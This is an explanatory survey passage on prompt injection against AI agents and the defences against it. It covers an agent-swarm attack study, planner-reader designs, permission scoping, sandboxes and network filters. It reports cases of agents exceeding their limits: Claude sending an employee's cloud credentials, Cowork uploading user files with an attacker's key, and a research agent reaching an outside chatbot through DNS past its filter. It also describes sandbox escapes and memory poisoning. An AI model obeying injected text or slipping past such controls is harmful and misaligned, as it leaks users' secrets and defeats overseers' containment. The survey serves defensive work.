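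In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do the work of a specialist attacker. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and mostly tested Google's own models. In each of 100 scenarios, an agent did a task for a user, and the attacker controlled part of the last tool result. The attack succeeded if the model's next step was a particular unrelated tool call with the right arguments. In one example, an agent that had booked a tutoring session for a user went on to record someone's blood pressure. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams wrote the attacks, sharing notes and their best attempts. They could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

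| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

These figures are for the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon itself. Weaker models almost never succeed against it within 150 attempts, which suggests that attacks will improve as models do. Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

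The test is harsher than real life in some ways. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs around its models, and they chose harmless actions so that a model could not refuse them as clearly wrong, as it could with stealing passwords. An agent that records a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send an SSH key. But several harmless steps can combine to cause harm.

Someone attacking a coding agent could also make hundreds of attempts without alerting the victim, because anyone can install the same agent and rehearse on a copy of the project. This weakens David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls while an attacker refines the text, since the failures would be in the attacker's own logs. Anthropic adds that after a successful attack, the victim's log shows only an authorized call that worked.

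### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

Another approach is to design the system so that a model can misread text without causing harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model plans the work and never sees untrusted content, while a second model reads that content but can't call tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks this against a policy before every tool call.

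*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reply to the latest email. The planner first writes a short program that fetches the email, uses the second model to extract the sender's address, and sends a reply there. An instruction hidden in the email can't change the subject or body of the reply, because the program has already fixed both. It might still make the second model return the wrong address, but the interpreter records that the address came from the email, so a policy can require the address to match a known contact.

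CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, with provable security, according to Maloyan and Namiot. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as much more secure than spotlighting, with a fairly modest loss of useful work, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it considerably slower than lighter defences. Choi and colleagues found a much larger loss of useful work with strict tracking of where data came from, which shows that the loss depends heavily on the system and the tasks.

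This design is probably hard to apply to programming. A planner can prepare an email reply without reading the email, but it can hardly plan a bug fix without reading the bug report, which puts untrusted text back in the planner's context.

*Authority Is Not a String* proposes a looser arrangement for coding agents, in which the agent may read the report and change its plan. Before the agent reads anything from the repository, the harness limits its permissions based on the developer's request alone, then checks every tool call against that limit. A request to review the issues in the Pacman game would not have included permission to open private repositories. An injection could still misuse whatever permissions the request did include, so the protection depends on how precisely developers say what they want, and they often make open-ended requests such as "Get this project running". On one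 older model, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when a banking request left the action most open, and 13.9% when the request fully specified it.

These designs also depend on identifying which text to distrust, so a poisoned skill or AGENTS.md file could get past them. Chang and colleagues describe another way around them. The agent saves an attacker's instruction to memory in one session and reads it back as trusted guidance in a later one.

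### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

Some defences work even if no one recognizes the attack or knows its class. A program that can't reach a password can't leak it, whether the program is a misled agent, a malicious package or a shell running part of a file's name.

Anthropic moved towards such limits after finding that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. It added a sandbox that lets commands write only inside the project's folder and blocks network access by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like a routine task but also asked Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection, although the person who entered the prompt was the victim. Claude's training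 did little to prevent this, because the request appeared to come from the user. Blocking the upload or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the attack in every run.

Sandboxing did not stop a prompt injection from getting a user's files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers planted a file containing instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. This contradicts an earlier Anthropic post, which said that with sandboxing, "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Anthropic now also checks whose key each request carries.

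Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured this trade-off with agents that had to upload a status report. Under a strict sandbox, they saw no harm from any attack, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but attacks could also steal secrets. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secrets file restored all the useful work, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without its label.

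Supply-chain malware creates a version of the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default sandbox in Codex lets commands read most files on the computer, including any that contain keys, and relies on blocking the network to stop commands from sending those files out. But an agent needs the network to download a package. If the developer allows access for an installation, a malicious install script may be able to read the keys and send them out. Downloading the package and then running its scripts offline would avoid this, at least for packages whose scripts don't need a connection.

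Network filters also miss some traffic. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report of a research agent that, with no attacker involved, reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. This worked because the filter did not cover DNS.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is safer than hiding them inside it. Docker Sandboxes does this with a program on the host that adds the real key to each outgoing request. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw, fixed on 30 November 2026, in how that program enforced the destinations a developer had approved. A third-party add-on that had changed could have a key sent to a new destination without the developer's approval and without escaping the sandbox. A credential with narrow permissions would still have limited the loss.

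Whether a sandbox contains command injection depends on where the flawed program runs. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. The servers now run like any other software the user has installed. If the invoice converter also ran outside the virtual machine, a command injected through a hostile file name would run outside the agent's sandbox, however strict the sandbox was.

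An attack can also escape the sandbox through an ordinary file. In July 2026 Pillar Security published a series of sandbox escapes. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains that the agent wrote a file inside its permitted folder and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it. OpenAI gives a similar example for Codex. An agent could alter the project's local copy of Prettier, a tool that tidies code, and the developer's editor would run the altered copy the next time someone saved a file. Codex makes some sensitive folders read-only, such as the one that holds git's automatic commands, but it can't do that for the whole project.

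An injected instruction can tell the agent to add a subtle security flaw to the invoice program. The agent needs no network connection, password or sandbox escape to do this, because the developer wants it to change the program. The developer will sooner or later run the result with real credentials, so whoever reviews the change has to catch the flaw. In NVIDIA's test, the attacker had left a comment in the code for the model that summarized the change.
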